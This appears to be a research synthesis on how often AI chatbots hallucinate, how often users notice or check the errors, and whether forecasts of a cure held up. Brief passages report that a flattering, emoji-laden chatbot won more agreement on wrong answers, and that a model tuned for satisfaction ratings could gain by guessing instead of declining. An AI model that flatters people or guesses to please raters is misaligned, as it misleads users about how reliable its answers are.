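People have been using AI more for some tasks that involve few facts. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026), multimedia was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages. A user who replaces some factual questions with requests for pictures will notice fewer false statements per 100 prompts, even if the model stays the same. However, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

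### Why are test questions harder?

Many tests, including SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, favour questions that earlier models had failed. This can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose people ask a model 10,000 questions. It has a 1% chance of getting each of 9,500 easy questions wrong and a 40% chance of getting each of 500 hard ones wrong. It makes 295 errors, a rate of about 3%. A tester then asks those 295 questions again. If the errors are independent, the model gets about 81 wrong, a rate of 27%.

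Newer models can often answer questions that earlier models got wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned an experiment using questions from Search Arena, where people compare answers from two models with web search. They looked for questions on which people had rated both answers as bad, but found that current models answered most of them correctly. They kept one and wrote five more. The question they kept was which global investment firm committed to a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but several sources described investments that met some of the conditions.

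When test writers replace easy material with harder material, as Vectara did, published error rates can stay high while models improve. A user whose questions stay the same would still see the improvement.

Tests also tend to include more obscure subjects than people ask about, and models learn facts about famous subjects more reliably. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database with about 118 million entries, and gives priority to less common types, such as paintings. It also adjusts scores for how well known each subject is, using measures such as page views and links. The type of fact matters too, since an album's artist, for example, is often better documented than its record label.

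It is well documented that benchmarks select hard questions, but estimates of how much easier everyday questions are rest partly on inference, because the usage studies classify what people want, not how obscure the facts are. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from OpenAI, which reported a far lower error rate for gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT prompts than on SimpleQA. However, the model had web search only for the ChatGPT prompts, and OpenAI counted only major errors in its responses to them.

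### Do people recognise false answers?

People recognise some false answers, but not reliably. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 Americans true and false answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance in February 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been told to write the false answers. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, participants rated the false answers only about 0.8 points lower than the true ones. Everyone saw equal numbers of each and the average rating was 3.5, so the false answers must have averaged about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale.

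Participants had to rate the accuracy of each answer, which probably made them more alert than usual. But they had not chosen the questions, and people may be better at spotting errors on subjects they know or care about.

The participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. A developer that relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore make its model guess more and see the ratings improve.

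Other experiments measure whether people follow a wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw a model's two best candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The remaining 39% may overstate how often they noticed an error, because some may have rejected a wrong suggestion only because they preferred another wrong answer. Only 28.9% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly.

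General experience in a field may not be enough to catch an AI's error in a particular case. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the others.

Fluent wording makes errors harder to detect because true and false answers can sound equally confident. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, reports that adding an explanation can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Source links and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. General warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its diagnostic advice.

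A chatbot's tone can also matter. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Some people got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

Sometimes readers may have no sense that anything is wrong. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded participants' brain activity while they judged AI-generated text. The recordings could help predict which content was hallucinated, but less well for hallucinations that participants had failed to identify.

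Users are more likely to notice obvious errors than plausible ones. In *Calibrated Trust*, 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Among those who said they had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Users can catch an answer that contradicts itself this way, but not a plausible wrong date.

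The one-in-five noticing rate in the worked example is therefore an assumption. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study measured whether people relied on an answer, while few measured whether they doubted it. Experiments also end too soon to capture errors people discover later, such as when they arrive at a shop that has closed. Researchers would get a better estimate by asking people which answers in their own recent conversations were wrong, then having experts check the same answers.

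### How often do people check sources?

People read AI answers much more often than they open the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on one of the Overview's sources. In another user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4, apparently on a five-point scale.

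People who rarely click a chatbot's links may still catch some errors. Someone who asks for the capital of Spain has no reason to open a link, and someone who doubts an answer may search separately. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people visited and found that only 1% of visits to ordinary websites came through links the chatbot supplied. Some participants checked answers regardless of the question, while others never felt the need to. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer.

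Checking doesn't always reveal the error either. In the same experiment, people who consulted more AI sources tended to answer more accurately, but those who visited more ordinary websites did not. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who were given references spent more time on the first task and clicked more, but invalid links in that task did not significantly reduce their trust in the AI search.

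Citations are also a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often (84.7%) but was accurate more often (93.7%). The two rates were not significantly related across the six models tested.

When readers check sources only occasionally, the errors they notice depend mainly on what they already know. For example, a reader might recognise 10% of errors unaided, open the sources for 12% of the remaining faulty answers, and find half of the errors there. That reader would notice 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12 × 0.5, or about 15%, of all errors. If the reader opened sources for only 1% of those remaining answers, the share would be about 10%.

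### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

Users probably notice few errors because obvious errors seem to decline faster than subtle ones as models improve. KGHaluBench prompts each model to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these are his occupation, place of birth and children.

The test first compares the overview with a description of the subject. If they differ too much, it records an error about the subject itself, as when a model describes the wrong person. Otherwise it checks the three details. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed the first check, excluding abstentions, and the percentage of details that failed the second. The detail figures in the top row are calculated from the results for individual models.

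| Comparison | Wrong subject (%) | Wrong details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models → large commercial models | 54.75 → 11.91 | About 52 → 27 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 10.8 → 8.2 | 28.7 → 23.9 |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | 15.2 → 10.3 | 29.1 → 24.4 |

Errors about the subject fell by 78% between the small and large models, while errors of detail fell by about half. This comparison is by model size, not date, but the GPT and Grok rows compare successive models and show a similar but much weaker pattern.

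The larger models also made fewer errors per answer. The share of answers with two or three wrong details fell from 53% to 19%, but about 40% still had exactly one. A biography that is correct except for the birthplace may be more misleading than a biography of the wrong person, because the correct details make the error more believable.

The detail rate overstates false claims because Robertson and colleagues also count a missing fact as wrong. Their automatic check of the subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, versus 88% for details. They did not test whether people noticed either kind of error, so the conclusion that the remaining errors are harder to see is an inference.

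If the errors that users notice most easily have fallen fastest, users will perceive a larger improvement than has occurred. Suppose an older model makes 10 errors about the subject and 30 errors of detail in 1,000 answers, and users notice 90% of the errors about the subject but 10% of the errors of detail. They notice 12 of the 40 errors. If a newer model makes 2 errors about the subject and 15 of detail, users notice about 3.3 of the 17. Total errors have fallen by 58%, but noticed errors have fallen by 73%.

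### A reader who knows every answer

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, avoided the problem of missed errors by asking models about himself. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers by hand. He used developer interfaces rather than chatbot apps. The paper describes a test of 29 models, although its results table lists 33.

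Thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 made two errors, the same number as GPT-4o. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. Grok 4 made at least nine.

Almost any reader other than Monperrus would have missed many of these errors. Several models gave the year of his doctorate as 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Grok 4 named the wrong supervisor and invented an interest in photography.

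A score of zero errors doesn't show that a model could give more correct information about Monperrus, because he did not count the true facts in each answer. The shortest answer, from the small model GPT-5 nano, contained no errors and was one-eighth the length of the longest. GPT-5 recommended other sources for accurate and up-to-date details.

### How little a clean record proves

Monperrus marked only one answer per model, and most people who form an opinion of a chatbot have checked few answers carefully. If a model makes an error in a share r of its answers, and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record can't exclude at 95% confidence:

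r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows the result for a reader who catches every error and for one who notices only one in five.

| Answers read without noticing an error | Limit if the reader catches every error | Limit if the reader notices one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | None |
| 10 | 26% | None |
| 50 | 6% | 29% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

Someone who has thoroughly checked 50 answers and found no error can therefore exclude only error rates above about 6%. If they only read the answers and would have noticed one error in five, they can't exclude even a rate of 25%. Using a model for weeks without noticing a mistake is compatible with some of the poor test results in earlier sections.

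Small samples are just as unreliable for comparing models. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and a user thoroughly checks 50 answers from each model. The user still has about a 35% chance of finding at least as many errors in the new model's answers as in the old one's. An improvement of that size is hard for one person to detect, though it would be clear in a test with thousands of questions.

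The formula also assumes that the person's later questions will be similar to the ones whose answers they checked. Fifty correct answers about cooking provide little evidence that answers about tax law will be correct.

### When experience looks worse than the average

People who work with difficult facts may notice far more errors than a typical user. The table applies the worked example to three people who each send 100 prompts a week. The inputs are again illustrative.

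| Person | Factual prompts (%) | Error rate (%) | Noticing rate (%) | Errors per week | Noticed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 40 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Author editing their own text | 10 | 5 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Specialist checking obscure facts | 90 | 20 | 80 | 18 | 14.4 |

The specialist notices 36 times as many errors as the typical user but receives nine times as many. The author and the typical user notice the same small number of errors, although the typical user receives four times as many as the author. These people could disagree about whether chatbots are reliable even if each describes their own experience accurately.

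Programmers, like specialists, can be well placed to notice errors, because false statements about code often become obvious when the code fails. In a June 2026 discussion on the forum Hacker News, a user called oshrimpton (2026) described "truly terrible experiences" with frontier models used as coding agents, which "just fabricate facts about codebases". Test results can also make chatbots look worse than they are in everyday use. In the same thread, one commenter was shocked by hallucination rates of 28% to 94% on AA-Omniscience, and another explained that these were conditional rates, which leave out correct answers.

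People who try to make a chatbot fail will also find more errors than ordinary users, and the failures they share are likely to be the most striking. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT. If each asked ten factual questions a week and one answer in a million were absurd enough to share, that would be 10,000 such answers a week. Someone who saw a few of them online could easily overestimate how common they are. A single serious failure may also stay in a person's memory longer than hundreds of correct answers, but none of the experiments above measured how well people remember errors.

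Users can also mistake correct answers for errors. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment wrongly assumed that the questions were too difficult for the chatbot, and checked every answer. If the person in the worked example wrongly judges 2% of their 38 correct factual answers a week to be false, they will see about 0.8 false errors a week, twice the number of real errors they notice.

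## Were forecasts of a cure right, and can the rate reach zero?

Forecasts that hallucinations would largely disappear by 2025 were wrong on any ordinary reading. Sceptics expected new models to keep hallucinating and were correct, though that was a much easier forecast to make. Several other predictions had no date or no test, so nobody can tell whether they were right. A model can reach a hallucination rate of zero by answering only what it can check, but it would then leave many questions unanswered.

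### The optimists

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz reports in *AI gets accurate* that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, then offered on X to bet $25,000 against the prediction. Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still made errors 20% of the time.

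Suleyman's forecast was wrong if its words are taken in their usual sense. GPT-4o, which was in wide use at the start of 2025, made about one false claim per response on OpenAI's ChatGPT prompts. The 20% definition, which comes only from his opponent, doesn't settle the question because it leaves out what the 20% is a percentage of. Under that definition, either man could claim to be right using the August 2025 system card for gpt-5-thinking. The model made a major false claim in 4.8% of its responses to ChatGPT prompts with search, but it answered 40% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly without search.

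OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also made a forecast in June 2023, at a university in Delhi. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will go away* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that "we won't still talk about these". The first prediction is too vague to judge, since Altman named neither a measure nor a size of improvement. The second was wrong, since Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) as the two years ran out and *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) a year later.

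The investor Reid Hoffman was bolder, offering in TIME's interview *Reid Hoffman* to bet "any sum of money" that developers could bring hallucinations down to the "human-expert rate within months". Marcus dates the interview to September 2023. Hoffman didn't say which experts or questions he meant, and he claimed only that developers could do it, so a bad result months later would not strictly have refuted him.

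The same problem affects Fortune's headline *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024), which reported the view of a former Google researcher. In April 2025, as that year ended, OpenAI released o3, which hallucinated more than o1. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the headline said hallucinations would be solvable by then, not that they would be solved.

In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that to avoid hallucinating, an AI "should do research first" and then decide which answers were best, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). He was partly right. Search removes many errors, but GPT-5.2 with search still had an average hallucination rate of 38% on HalluHard. Rusanov (2024) reported in *NVIDIA CEO tells when AI will stop «hallucinating»* that by November 2024 Huang thought a solution was several years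 away. Two years later it is too early to judge that forecast.

### The sceptics

In September 2023, Marcus went "on the record" predicting that GPT-5 would still hallucinate if it was "just a bigger version trained on more data", and said "the same with GPT-6" (GZERO Media, *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?*, 2023).

GPT-5 and GPT-6 both hallucinate. A month after GPT-5 came out, Kalai and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 paper that "ChatGPT also hallucinates". The most specific figure for GPT-6 comes from a minor news site. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra made factual errors in 16.7% of responses on OpenAI's internal benchmarks at low reasoning effort, down from 53.6%.

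Marcus's forecast assumed that GPT-5 would just be a bigger version of GPT-4. GPT-5 could also reason at length and search the web, so strictly speaking, the test he described never took place. His forecast was also safe, because a single hallucination would have confirmed it.

Marcus went further in *ChatGPT at age two*. He conceded that hallucinations "may have declined" but wrote that on factuality and reliability "we are still pretty much where we were". That was too strong even in late 2024, because GPT-4 had already invented far fewer references than GPT-3.5 in Walters and Wilder's test.

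Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable", a prediction that can never be confirmed because it has no deadline. But she also said that if developers made models right more often, the remaining failures would probably be obscure ones that readers find harder to notice. The results from KGHaluBench are consistent with this, since larger models reduced errors about the subject more than errors of detail.

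### Do models err less than people?

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans" and do so "in more surprising ways", though he said "it really depends how you measure it" (BusinessGhana, *AI models hallucinate less than humans*).

No published test has put the same questions to people and models under the same conditions, so it isn't settled how they compare. The nearest human baseline comes from Wei and colleagues, who had a person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The grader marked 94.4% of those answers correct, almost the same as the 95% that gpt-5-thinking can reach with search. The person presumably looked the answers up too, since few people would know facts such as who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

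That suggests rough parity on short questions with findable answers. Without sources, the comparison would depend on whether the rate measures accuracy or wrong answers. Most people would know very few SimpleQA answers, so their accuracy could be much lower than a model's. But they would also know that they didn't know, and would probably give fewer wrong answers than a model that guesses wrong on 40% of the questions.

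Amodei's second point is easier to illustrate than to measure. Someone who had read Sam Illingworth's paper on community poetry might misremember its date, but probably wouldn't report that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

### What forecasting sites expected

On 12 June 2023, Metaculus, a site where people assign probabilities to future events, opened the question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). It asked whether OpenAI would release, by 30 June 2025, a product that hallucinated five times less than GPT-4 had at launch. The question resolved as "No". Forecasters had shared the industry's optimism for a time. An earlier copy of the page shows a community forecast of 80% when 47 people had taken part, but the final forecast was 10%, with 65 participants.

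A second question, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), opened on the same day. The community forecast was 16 November 2024, but the question resolved as 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. The significant improvement came six months earlier than forecasters expected. A fivefold improvement did not arrive by its deadline.

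It is hard to say by how much the forecast missed. GPT-5 came out about five weeks after the deadline. Its reasoning version had a rate of 4.8% on ChatGPT prompts, which would be a fivefold improvement on any model with a rate of 24% or more. GPT-4o's rate was 20.6%, and OpenAI did not include the original GPT-4 in the test. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 40%, so no earlier model could have been five times worse, as that would require a rate of 200%.

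One question on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions with play money, avoids this problem by naming its test. It asks whether OpenAI will release a frontier model before 2027 that, without internet access, declines SimpleQA questions at least five times as often as it gets them wrong. That means a conditional hallucination rate of at most one in six, or 17%. The ratio of abstentions to wrong answers was about 1:8 for gpt-5-thinking and 2:1 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Traders put the chance at 59% at one point.

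### Why a calibrated model must make things up

Kalai and Vempala showed that, for one kind of model and one kind of fact, the hallucination rate cannot reach zero, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Of these, 600 are about famous people who are each mentioned more than once, and 400 are about people who are mentioned only once. If one sentence were removed at random, there would be a 40% chance that the rest of the text did not contain the same fact. This percentage, called the Good–Turing estimate, is also a good estimate of how often the next sentence from the same source would give a birthday that the text has not yet mentioned.

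A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, produces statements with roughly the frequencies of real text. If 40% of real birthday sentences would be new, about 40% of the model's must be new too. But the model has no way to know those birthdays. It can only pick a plausible date, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Leaving out small statistical terms, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

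The argument applies only to arbitrary facts, meaning those that nothing else in the text implies. It does not cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that usually appear more than once, such as the titles of well-known articles and books. Better training could therefore remove many invented references.

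The last term in the formula allows a model to avoid errors. A model that repeated only birthdays it had seen would make none, but its output would no longer match the frequencies of real text. Developers already move models away from those frequencies in post-training by teaching them to say "I don't know". The theorem therefore explains why a freshly pretrained model makes things up, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for the chatbots people use.

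### Is hallucination inevitable for any computer program?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that does not depend on calibration or rare facts. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, and show that every computable model must hallucinate somewhere.

The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. In a simple case with three models and three yes-or-no questions, the correct answer to question 1 is defined as the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as the opposite of model 2's, and likewise for the third. Each model is then wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues extend this to an endless list of models and questions, and define the correct answers so that each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

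The proof is mathematically sound, but it has little bearing on chatbots. It defines the "correct" answers so that the models get them wrong, and it counts an abstention as a failure whenever the abstention differs from the correct output. It also gives no error rate. A model could fail on infinitely many questions without anyone noticing if it failed only on questions longer than a million words.

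Atsushi Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, makes this objection precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suzuki argues that enough good training data can make the probability of meeting one of those failures as small as one likes. But this condition is hard to meet. A private person's birthday, for example, may appear in only one sentence in the world, which is the case Kalai and Vempala describe.

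### Zero errors by answering less

A model can avoid false answers altogether if it is allowed to decline questions. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that always replies "I don't know." They also describe a more useful one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines everything else. Neither theorem rules out such models, because one applies only to calibrated models and the other counts declining as an error.

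The drawback is that cautious models leave questions unanswered. For the two most cautious Gemini 4 models, that is at least about a third of AA-Omniscience. Looking things up can recover many of the missing answers, but it brings back some risk of error.

Users disagree about how many correct answers they would give up for fewer wrong ones. In the discussion under Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, one trader preferred a system that was right 80% of the time and wrong 0.1% of the time to one that was right 99% and wrong 1%. Another replied that a system answering only 80% of questions would handle little more than trivial ones.

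### How to word a forecast that can be resolved

That Manifold question also has a flaw to avoid: it didn't define "fixed" at the start, and the clarifications posted later conflict. Under one, a reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucinations would count as a fix. Under another, a single prompt that still produced a hallucination could count against a fix, and both conditions could easily be met at once.

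A later update to its successor, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, settled one ambiguity by allowing web search and other tools. Even Metaculus, a careful site, annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

A forecast about hallucinations needs a named question set, the tools allowed, a denominator, a minimum accuracy and a grader. The minimum accuracy matters because a limit on errors alone rewards silence. Under Manifold's 5:1 rule, a model with 10% right, 15% wrong and 75% abstentions would pass unless someone judged the result "obviously rigged". One possible wording is:

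> By 31 December 2027, Artificial Analysis will publish an AA-Omniscience version 1.1 result in which a publicly available model answers at least 80% of all questions correctly and at most 3% incorrectly. Abstentions and partly correct answers stay in the denominator. The model must work without web search or other tools, at one stated effort setting, and no other model may answer in its place. The grading model and its instructions must be the ones in use on 5 December 2026. Results on later versions do not count, and the forecast is void if Artificial Analysis publishes no version 1.1 results in 2027.

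No model meets this standard in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is one point short on accuracy, at 79%, but gives about four times as many wrong answers as the standard allows. Its published runs also use a fallback model, which the standard forbids. The two cautious Gemini 4 models stay under the limit on wrong answers but fall at least 15 points short on accuracy.

The clause about later versions is stricter than in some existing questions. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* uses the latest official version if OpenAI changes the tasks. That rule would be risky for AA-Omniscience, as the October 2026 revision showed.

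The limit is above zero because no number of correct answers can prove that a model never makes an error. The forecast covers only expert questions answered from memory. A forecast about everyday use would need a fixed sample of real prompts, answered with search on, and a limit on the share of responses that contain a false claim.
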